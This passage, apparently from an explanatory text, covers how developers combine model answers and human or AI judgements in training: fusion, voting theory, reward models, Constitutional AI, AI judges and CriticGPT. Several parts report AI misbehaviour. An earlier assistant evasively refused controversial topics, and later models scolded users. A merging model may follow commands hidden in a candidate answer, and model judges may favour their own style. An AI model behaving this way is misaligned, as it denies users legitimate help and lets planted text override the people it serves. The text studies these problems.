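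The main question for training data is whether a model learns more from fused answers than from selected ones. Khairi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 111 billion parameters on each kind, using the same 10,000 prompts translated into nine languages. The model won 22.8% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash before this training, 43.8% after training on selected answers, and 46.3% after training on fused ones. Selected answers therefore produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that fused answers did. A model with 7 billion parameters benefited from fusion on translation but not on open requests.

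Merging answers seems to be a separate skill from writing them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a mixture won 63.8% of comparisons when WizardLM wrote all the candidates, but only 52.9% when WizardLM merged the six models' answers. Khairi and colleagues found that small models merge badly, and that win rates rose by 5.5 points when they replaced a 27-billion-parameter merging model with Command A.

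Much stronger models show the same split. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to report errors in translations. The models may mark the same error with different boundaries or disagree about how serious it is, so a simple vote wouldn't work. Claude merged the three reports far better than GPT-5.4 did, although it missed more errors when working alone. By two measures, the merged reports matched human experts at least as well as the experts matched one another.

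### When weak candidates dilute strong ones

A merging model that reads good and bad answers together may copy from the bad ones. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing answers from six models with six answers from WizardLM. On its own, WizardLM won 53% of comparisons, against an average of 37% for the six models. When Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merged the WizardLM answers, the result won 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture of six models.

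Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite, with 61.3% for six different models and 56.7% for six answers from one. Li, Lin and colleagues suspected that the earlier test had used a weaker model as the single source, and the earlier paper's figures support this. Its 56.7% matches the result it gives for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the source of candidates, while WizardLM in that role reached 63.8%, higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

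Li, Lin and colleagues also tried mixing three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively. On each subject, none of the 13 mixtures they tested did as well as repeated answers from that subject's specialist. When they combined the subjects into one test, which should favour a mixture, two of the mixtures beat repeated answers from a single model, but by less than half a percentage point. Across more than 200 experiments, the quality and variety of the candidates both helped, but quality mattered more.

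Khairi and colleagues disagree. In their tests, answers fused from five different models won 65.4% of comparisons, while answers fused from five attempts by DeepSeek-V3 won 59.0%, about the same as selecting one of those attempts. Replacing one of the five models with a much smaller version lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points. But Li, Lin and colleagues recommend repeated answers from the *best* model, and Khairi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as weaker than Command A on this test. Their result shows that fusing answers from different models works better than fusing repeated answers from an ordinary member of the group.

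The two findings are compatible if variety helps only among models of similar strength. Wang's six models scored between 25% and 53% individually, so most of the candidates lowered the average. The five in the later study seem to have been more evenly matched, and they probably differed in their knowledge. A developer with one clearly better model should start by sampling it several times.

### What merging cannot repair

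Fusion works by comparing candidates, so it doesn't help with an error they all share. If all three Paris plans recommended the Louvre, the fused plan would probably recommend it too. In the five-part example, if the three candidates always made the same mistakes, the chance of a fully correct answer would stay at 17% no matter how well someone merged them. A merging model can sometimes correct a shared error from its own knowledge, but it would then be answering the question itself.

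Good parts may also conflict. The locker in plan A is useful only because the train leaves from the same station. Carelessly merging plans A and B could leave the luggage at the Gare de Lyon and send the traveller to the Gare du Nord, which is worse than either plan alone. The formulas above assume that parts don't depend on one another, which is least realistic in a proof, where each step relies on earlier ones.

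This may explain why fusion does little for mathematics. Khairi and colleagues found cases where it did worse than selection, and suggest that tasks with a single right answer either don't suit fusion or need a specially trained merging model. In Li, Lin and colleagues' tests, a single answer from the mathematics specialist model was right 69.6% of the time. Merging several of its answers raised this only to 69.8% when the specialist did the merging, and lowered it to 68.4% when a general model did.

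Merging can introduce faults of its own. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training a model with fused answers, reports that phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" can leak into the text, though the user has never seen the candidates. The merging model also tends to copy the candidates' formatting, so the instructions have to forbid both. It can also follow commands hidden in a candidate. Khairi and colleagues think this may be a greater risk for fusion than for selection. They haven't tested this, but suggest filtering out unsafe candidates first.

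A fused answer is a new text that nobody has judged. When an expert picks the best of several legal memos, the client receives a memo that the expert has read. If a model then merges the memos, the expert has to read the result too, which could take another hour, going by GDPval's figures. This second reading can be quicker if the expert concentrates on what changed. Khairi and colleagues traced most of the fused text to particular candidates by matching strings of words, which would let an expert start with the places where passages from different candidates meet and with any text that matches no candidate. However, even a sentence copied exactly can become false in a new context.

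A developer can guard against a poor merger by putting the fused answer back among the candidates and letting the judge choose, as the Habermas Machine does when members compare the revised statement with the first winner. A poor merger then loses to a good original if the judge can tell which is better. Access to sources can help with that judgement. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for answering biomedical questions in which a model replaced majority voting and could either pick an answer or write a combined one. The model received the retrieved sources along with the candidates, so it could reject a claim that the sources didn't support even if most candidates made it. This worked especially well on questions that asked for a yes or no, a name or a list, where the sources make it easier to verify an answer.

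## Combining the judgements of several people

Adding judges helps only with some disagreements. When annotators share a standard, such as wanting the correct date for the Moon landing, the others' votes can correct one who misremembers the year. But when one annotator wants a short answer and another wants a detailed one, averaging their choices hides the difference in their standards.

### Why a majority can beat its members

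The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member is right with the same probability a, independently of the others. If a is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For three judges,

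P(majority right) = a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

because either all three are right or exactly two are.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 98% |
| 45% | 43% | 38% | 16% |

The last row shows that voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. In the Great Wall example, the true answer got 39% of the votes when a fifth of the judges checked the facts. A majority of three such judges would choose it 34% of the time, and a majority of nine only 25%.

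The theorem also requires the judges' errors to be independent. Judges who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because their errors can have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared conditions like noise or heat. Annotators read the same instructions and the same two answers, and the same researchers have often trained them. If one annotator believes a confidently stated falsehood, the others are more likely to believe it too.

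A defender of the theorem could apply it separately to each kind of pair. Among pairs where one answer contains a confident falsehood, errors may well be independent, because the falsehood that misleads everyone is held fixed. But most judges may be wrong about such pairs, and then adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because the assumptions that make independence believable make competence doubtful. It finds it more reasonable to claim only that larger groups tend to do better, and rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible.

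### Testing the theorem on annotators

The annotators who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 72% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, the earlier formula A = a² + (1 − a)² makes each of them right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time. A fourth judge of the same ability would agree with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

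0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78%

The measured result was very close. On pairs that enough annotators had judged, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers are a fair substitute for the fourth judge, because single annotators agreed with them exactly as often as with one another.

The annotators cannot all have agreed on the obvious pairs and guessed on the rest. If they had, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

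But the close fit doesn't prove the theorem's assumptions, because other assumptions also fit. For example, if judges were right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 74% of the time on the other half, one vote would give 72% agreement and three votes would give 77%.

A shared misconception could also go unnoticed. Suppose that 83% of judges favour the same answer in every pair, but that this answer is wrong in one pair out of ten. The agreement rates are still 72% and 78%, as before. But a single judge is now right only about 76% of the time and a majority of three 84% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

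Differences in taste would produce the same figures even if nobody made any mistakes. If 83% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and the rest always prefer the longer one, a single annotator agrees with another 72% of the time, while the majority vote of three agrees with a fourth 78% of the time. A rise in agreement therefore can't show whether voting has corrected errors or overruled a minority.

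### Three votes on one pair or one vote on each of three

Although three votes were more reliable than one, Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one label (one recorded choice) per comparison, so that annotators could get through more comparisons. A calculation supports them. If judges are right with probability a, one label provides

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about which answer is better. At a = 0.83 this is 0.35 bits, so one label on each of three pairs provides 1.04 bits. Three labels on the same pair provide only 0.69, because the second and third partly repeat the first, and 0.61 if the developer records only the majority. The labour is about the same, since every judge has to read two answers either way. New pairs also cover more prompts, and a reward model that learns from many similar pairs averages out some of the errors without anyone taking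 a vote.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of dividing up about 50,000 judgements. They trained models to predict what share of judges would prefer the second of two answers, using either ten judgements on each of 5,000 pairs or one on each of 50,000. For the Gemma-2-9B model, the version trained on single judgements matched the majority on 87% of new pairs, compared with 83% for the version trained on repeated judgements. However, they used reinforcement learning for the single judgements and imitation for the repeated ones, so the training method may explain part of the difference. The judgements also came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a variety of characters.

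Repeated labels are more useful when the verdict on a particular pair matters, above all in a test set. If annotators are right 83% of the time, a perfect reward model would seem wrong on 17% of a test set with single labels, but on only 8% of one with majority labels. A developer also needs several annotators to judge some of the same pairs to find out how reliable each annotator is.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

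A simple majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best annotator would do better alone.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for weighting judges when nobody knows the right answers. In its simplest form, it works like this:

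1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates from how often they depart from the provisional answers.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving reliable judges more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer. It can therefore allow for a judge who rarely condemns a harmless reply but often misses a harmful one. For a plain choice between two answers, with equal errors in both directions, each vote gets a weight of

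log(a / (1 − a))

This gives the annotator who is right 90% of the time a weight of 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each. When they both disagree with her, she is still right 80% of the time, so the method uses her judgement.

It may seem impossible to identify the best judge without an answer key, but agreement rates contain the necessary information. If errors are independent, the rate A at which judges i and j agree satisfies

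2A − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

The best annotator in the example agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three agreement rates are enough to work out all three annotators' abilities, as long as the annotators are better than chance. But 52% is so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it takes about 2,500 shared pairs to detect the difference. The method needs much less data when annotators are competent, but it has little to correct if they are all about equally competent.

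A more serious problem arises when people hold different standards. If 83% of annotators always prefer shorter answers and the other 17% want detail, the method estimates that the 17% are nearly always wrong. It gives them a negative weight, so each of their votes for a long answer counts as evidence for the short one. That would be sensible for annotators who had misread the buttons, but here it reverses a real preference. Similarly, if most judges share a misconception, the method gives the least weight to the few who looked up the facts.

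Votes can help a developer tell careless mistakes from differences in taste if the records show who cast them. Different people tend to make careless mistakes on different pairs of answers, whereas a difference in taste makes the same people disagree in the same direction repeatedly. A stable misconception produces the same pattern as a difference in taste, so a developer may have to ask people for their reasons.

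### When the majority goes round in a circle

If people hold different standards, there may be no majority view. Suppose three annotators rank three accounts of the Moon landing. A is the shortest, B is the funniest and C is the most detailed.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a developer first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If the developer starts with B and C, A wins, so the order of the comparisons determines the outcome.

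A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent this circle, because it gives each answer one score. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, even though two of the three people prefer the same answer each time.

A better voting rule can't remove the difficulty altogether. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem. It shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet three basic conditions of fairness: respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and give no single person the power to decide everything.

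Some rules still handle circles better than others. In the OpenAssistant project, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked conversations between a user and an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project merged the volunteers' rankings using a rule called ranked pairs. The rule lists the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a circle with those already accepted.

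Suppose nine people rank the same accounts. Four agree with Ana, three with Ben and two with Chloe. B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The rule accepts the first two results and skips the third, so the final order is A, B, C. This goes against the five people who preferred C to A, but any other way of breaking the circle would go against a larger majority.

OpenAssistant required only three rankings per set of replies. When three people's rankings of three answers form a circle, every majority is 2 to 1, so the rule has no weakest majority to drop and must break the tie arbitrarily. Circles may have been rare, because under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, each message had at most two replies, and a circle needs at least three. However, the settings changed during the project.

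### The voting rule inside RLHF

Training a reward model on several people's judgements applies a voting rule, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ, the usual training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other candidates.

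*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores with the lowest loss rank answers by their actual average win rates. The loss is lowest when the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

This can produce an odd winner. Suppose the model offers three answers to the earlier question about a quarrel with a parent. One recommends a frank talk, another recommends asking a relative to mediate, and the third gives the same advice as the second in clumsier words. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer the talk to both versions of mediation, and 40 prefer both versions to the talk. All 100 prefer the well-written version of mediation to the clumsy one.

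| Answer | Votes against talk | Votes against mediation | Votes against clumsy mediation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mediation | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Clumsy mediation | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

Mediation gets the highest score because it has the highest average, even though a majority prefers the talk to both alternatives. The best-fitting scores put mediation about 0.3 above the talk, so the reward model would predict that 58% of people choose mediation over the talk, when only 40% do. If the clumsy version were left out, the talk would get the higher score.

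*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. Halpern and colleagues think that near-duplicates make this a particular concern for language models. A model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, and the number of versions of each idea depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers as well as on what people want.

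To remove noise, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, so the reward model ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The talk wins two contests, mediation one and the clumsy version none, so the talk comes first. The model therefore learns to give the opposite advice from what it would have learned without the majority vote.

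Neither rule is simply better. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable and marks down answers that divide them. That can yield a good compromise, though critics say it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of the talk claimed to prefer the clumsy version of mediation to the good one, the average for good mediation would fall to 40 and the talk would win.

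Neither rule measures how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. If, for example, 80% of users would lose 1 point of benefit from the extra text and 20% would gain 20, including it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that following the most intense preferences is also risky, because a small group with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

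The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model is trained on a few comparisons per prompt and has to generalise from other prompts, so it follows the Borda rule only approximately. Voting theory also usually assumes a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model can keep writing new answers and changes as people judge it.

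Training on several people's judgements requires a way to combine them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should do this deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from individual preferences. They want the theory to guide whom developers ask and what kind of feedback they collect, as well as how they combine it.

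### When several answers would do

People sometimes accept more than one answer, but a forced choice hides this. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. An annotator may accept either date, depending on how they interpret the question.

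Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics where people's backgrounds might affect their views. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

This result is less striking than it looks, because participants approved 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that different groups supported different answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such differences, since some defended the discarded answers on local, practical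 or cultural grounds.

The study also shows how picking a winner for each prompt can create a false favourite. The answers in position A won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, but B received the most approvals (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). Ties are common with only three judges, and A's lead is close to what breaking every tie alphabetically would produce.

An ordinary reward model doesn't discard the runner-up, since it gives close answers similar scores. But the training that follows can exaggerate a small gap. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty for change. In the notation used for InstructGPT, it is

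p_new(answer) ∝ p_SFT(answer) × e^(r/β)

Suppose that 52.5% of people prefer one answer to another, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds of the model giving the favoured answer rather than the other are multiplied at the optimum by e⁵, or about 148. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula shows how an almost even split among annotators can lead the model to choose the same answer almost every time.

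### Predicting how opinion divides

Instead of one score, a reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data did not include labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. When they trained a separate model on each half, the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they trained one model on the combined data, this fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict between the two standards even without the labels.

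They then tested whether this information could help resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The best of the new models did so on 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each answer's predicted range, which penalises answers that do very badly by one of the standards. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

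Li and colleagues predict the split of votes on a pair directly. Their model states a probability p that a judge would prefer the second answer, and receives a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the judge did prefer it and 0 if not. If 73% of judges prefer the second answer, a model that says 73% earns 0.80 on average, while one that says 100% earns 0.73. No other statement earns more than the true share, so the model can learn how opinion divides even if each pair has only one judge.

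In their tests, the trained model's predictions were closer to the actual split than the probabilities the untrained model gave when asked. But the split was again among characters played by Gemini. On a separate set of human judgements, the trained Gemma model matched people's choices 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. This doesn't show that it can predict how people divide.

### One standard or several

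Training to a single standard makes sense when a question has a right answer. If a fifth of annotators think that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the model shouldn't give that advice a fifth of the time. A common standard can also help annotators settle some differences of taste. OpenAssistant instructed volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and not to rank replies by personal beliefs or length. An annotator who dislikes long answers but follows these rules will still vote for a long one if it best answers the question. Much apparent disagreement also isn't worth preserving, since some votes record no preference.

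But somebody has to choose the standard, and a majority of annotators isn't a majority of users. Most of the 270 OpenAssistant contributors surveyed identified as male, and a small number of volunteers supplied a large share of the data. Merging three of their rankings makes the result more representative only of these volunteers. A majority label also removes the evidence that a question was controversial, which a developer would need to notice a case like the Pell Grant.

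It makes sense to store each person's vote, with a code identifying the voter, even when the first model will use only one standard. A developer can calculate the majority from the votes at any time, but cannot recover the votes if only the majority was kept.

A model can preserve disagreement by presenting several views in one reply, rather than picking a side at random. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers who wrote the assistant's replies to mention at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for an opinion. On Malaysian independence, a reply that gives both dates and explains what happened in each year could be acceptable to people on either side. The quarrel with a parent is harder, because the user can't both confront the parent now and leave it to a relative. The model can describe both options and ask about the family, but annotators can reward such a reply only if it is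 among the candidates they see.

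## Using models to extend human judgement

Careful human votes on model answers are expensive to collect, but models can help a developer get more use from each one. A model can judge in a person's place, point out mistakes to a person who is judging, apply criteria that a person has written, or select the answers that a person most needs to see. People then make fewer decisions, so a mistake in any one of them affects more of the training.

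### Sixteen principles in place of votes on harm

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to do without any human judgements of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them.

Training began with a model that was helpful but had not learned to avoid harm. It answered requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each request, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

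The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each request. A separate model read both and used one of the principles to choose between them. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

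The labels were probabilities instead of plain choices, so a comparison could count as 70% for one answer. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain every time, and training on those labels produced extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 between two scores, so no single label could push them far apart.

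Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the test was uneven, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the people who made the older comparisons had no such instruction. So part of the gain may come from better instructions rather than from replacing human judges.

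Still, the episode shows that written principles are easier to correct than human comparisons. A developer can reword a bad principle and run the model again, whereas Anthropic would have needed new comparisons from people to correct the crowdworkers' taste for evasion. Bai and colleagues reworded their principles to discourage accusatory answers after their models began to scold users and to tell them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to all sorts of harmful requests. The change seemed to help.

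People still chose the principles, made every judgement of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests. Each principle was the basis for about 11,400 comparisons on average, but the researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should rework them.

### A direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained matching models, some on AI comparisons and others on human ones. For the summary task, they showed Google's PaLM 2 a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They then measured the probabilities that its next token would be "1" or "2", repeated this with the candidates in reverse order, and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these averages, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

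People judged the final models. The first two rows of the table show wins against a model trained without reinforcement learning, and the third shows the share of replies they considered harmless.

| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. In direct comparisons of summaries, each model won half the time. An AI label cost about six cents at 2023 prices, which Lee and colleagues estimate was less than a tenth of the price of a human label.

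Lee and colleagues also report that the AI labels for summaries matched people's choices 78% of the time, and compare this with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among people. The comparison unfairly favours the model, because they kept only pairs on which the annotators had been highly confident, while the human figures also cover harder pairs.

The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels, yet people liked the finished models equally well. Its accuracy was 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and the difference was larger for helpful dialogue (67.8% against 76.0%). The reward model trained on human labels may have learned habits of those particular annotators, which would help it predict their other choices without improving the summaries. Training on both kinds of label together did not improve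 results further.

A model can be trained on its own judgement, without a stronger model as the judge. Lee and colleagues had a model score its own answers to requests for help from 1 to 10, and trained it on those scores. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can use its judgement to improve on its own writing.

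### Biases of position and style

A model can prefer an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries and measured how often each size of PaLM 2 chose the same position again, which meant choosing the other summary.

| Size of judge | Same position both times | Overall match with people | Estimated match when the choice survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
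| Large | 18% | 78.0% | 84% |
| Small | 21% | 73.8% | 80% |
| Extra small | 56% | 62.7% | 79% |

The last column assumes that labels decided by position are no better than chance. On that assumption, the smallest model judges nearly as well as the next size up when it responds to the summaries, but position decides more than half of its choices. Averaging the two orders removes the bias towards one position, but it doesn't show which summary is better in the cases where position decided.

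Swapping works as a test because it leaves both answers unchanged. A model's preference for its own style is harder to isolate, because removing the style from an answer means rewriting it. This preference could have affected the scores in *UltraFeedback*, a large public collection of AI feedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them all. GPT-4 was in that pool, so it would have graded its own work on about 24% of prompts. If it favours its own phrasing, a reward model trained on those scores will reward that phrasing as if it were quality.

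A developer can test whether a judge favours its own answers by comparing how often it prefers them with how often people do on the same pairs. If people choose GPT-4's answer 60% of the time and GPT-4 chooses it 75% of the time, the difference is about 0.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Some of that difference might be deserved, because the model may notice merits that people miss. Testing the judge on questions with known answers would help to settle how much.

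Cui and colleagues included several sizes of model from the same family, so that the same style appeared in both good and bad answers and a reward model could not simply learn to favour one family's style.

Three students judged 400 pairs, with ties allowed, and agreed with one another on 55–58% of them. GPT-4 agreed with a single student on 59.7% and with the majority of the three on 68.6%. By this measure, GPT-4 could stand in for a student at least as well as another student could.

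But similar averages can hide large differences. On 266 pairs, Cui and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on a model they had trained with GPT-4's feedback. Its average win rate was 67.3% when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when people did. On one of the three test sets, though, its win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 and only 46.3% with people, while on another it was 57.1% with GPT-4 and 68.1% with people. Claude 3 Sonnet, which comes from a different developer, gave it an overall win rate of 76.1%, also higher than people did, so adding a second model judge won't necessarily correct the first one's errors.

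People and GPT-4 also disagreed about reasoning tasks, which included code, mathematics and logic. An expert worked out the right answers, and the resulting record of wins, ties and losses closely matched the people's verdicts, whereas GPT-4 had recorded too many losses.

In 2026 Subasic and colleagues also found single model judges unreliable when they compared them with human ratings of replies in everyday conversations. Combining several judges and other measures raised the correlation with those ratings by about 30%, but the combination still needed human ratings to learn from.

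### Copied mistakes

A common objection is that a model trained on human judgements will copy people's errors and spread them more widely. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model, including subtle ones such as choosing an answer for its opening words. Lee and colleagues say that training on AI feedback could also amplify the judging model's biases.

An invented example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose that people are wrong on 17% of comparisons, 12% through independent slips and 5% through a misconception they all share. A model learns from 10,000 of their labels and then labels a million new pairs. If it has seen enough similar cases, the slips cancel out but the misconception remains. The model is wrong on only 5% of pairs, so it is more accurate than any of the people who labelled its training data. But the misconception now accounts for 50,000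 wrong labels instead of 500, and no independent errors remain to make the data look unreliable.

Refusing AI feedback doesn't avoid the objection, which applies equally to ordinary RLHF because the reward model also learns from human choices. The better question is whether people can make their judgements more accurate before a model learns from them. One proposal is to have them judge parts of an answer instead of the whole.

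### Mistakes that people plant

The best evidence for this reply comes from work on code. Saunders and colleagues had already shown that people find more flaws with a model's help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs. The difficulty was that people who can't find a bug themselves also can't tell which of two critiques has missed it.

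Their solution was to have people create the bugs:

1. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT and inserted a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
4. They then ranked three model-written critiques together with their own description.

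The ranking was much easier than an ordinary review because the contractor already knew where the bug was. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the critic against it. They also collected rankings for unaltered programs, but contractors agreed less often about those, and the critics trained on them were worse.

CriticGPT, for example, found a flaw in a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir-old" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out that similarly named folders could get around the restriction and suggested a safer test.

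For comparison, contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

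Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had introduced itself. People had already found all of these bugs once, so they were easier for people to find than the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues accept that some programmers could surely beat the models. Their contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models did and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

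CriticGPT's weakness was that it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques found more real problems and invented more, so the researchers had it write 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

reward + m × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique's score is its reward plus m for each passage it criticises. One critique has a reward of 1.0 and criticises three passages, while another has a reward of 0.7 and criticises six. The first scores higher if m is 0.05 (1.15 to 1.0), and the second scores higher if m is 0.2 (1.9 to 1.6). Someone has to choose m, and the right choice depends on whether a missed bug or a false alarm does more harm.

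A person working with the critic can reduce the false alarms. When contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, they often deleted some but less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews and caught more bugs than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT's training had involved code. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the objection, since a model trained on human judgements detected mistakes that human judges had missed. It could do this because the people who trained it had answered an easier question than the annotators had.

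However, people can plant only mistakes they recognise. A contractor who wrongly believes that a piece of code is secure won't insert it as a bug, and may reject a correct warning about it. Planting also suits faults in one place, so it is less useful when every line of a program is correct but the program solves the wrong problem.

### Criteria that experts write once

A rubric divides judgement differently. An expert lists what a good answer to a prompt must contain, and a model checks each candidate against the list. Lambert describes rewards based on rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can verify the answer. In a simple version,

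score = sum of the points for every criterion that the answer meets

For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, a doctor might write the rubric below, under which the curt but correct answer scores 8 out of 10 and the warm but dangerous one scores −3.

| Criterion | Points | Curt answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | 5 | 0 |
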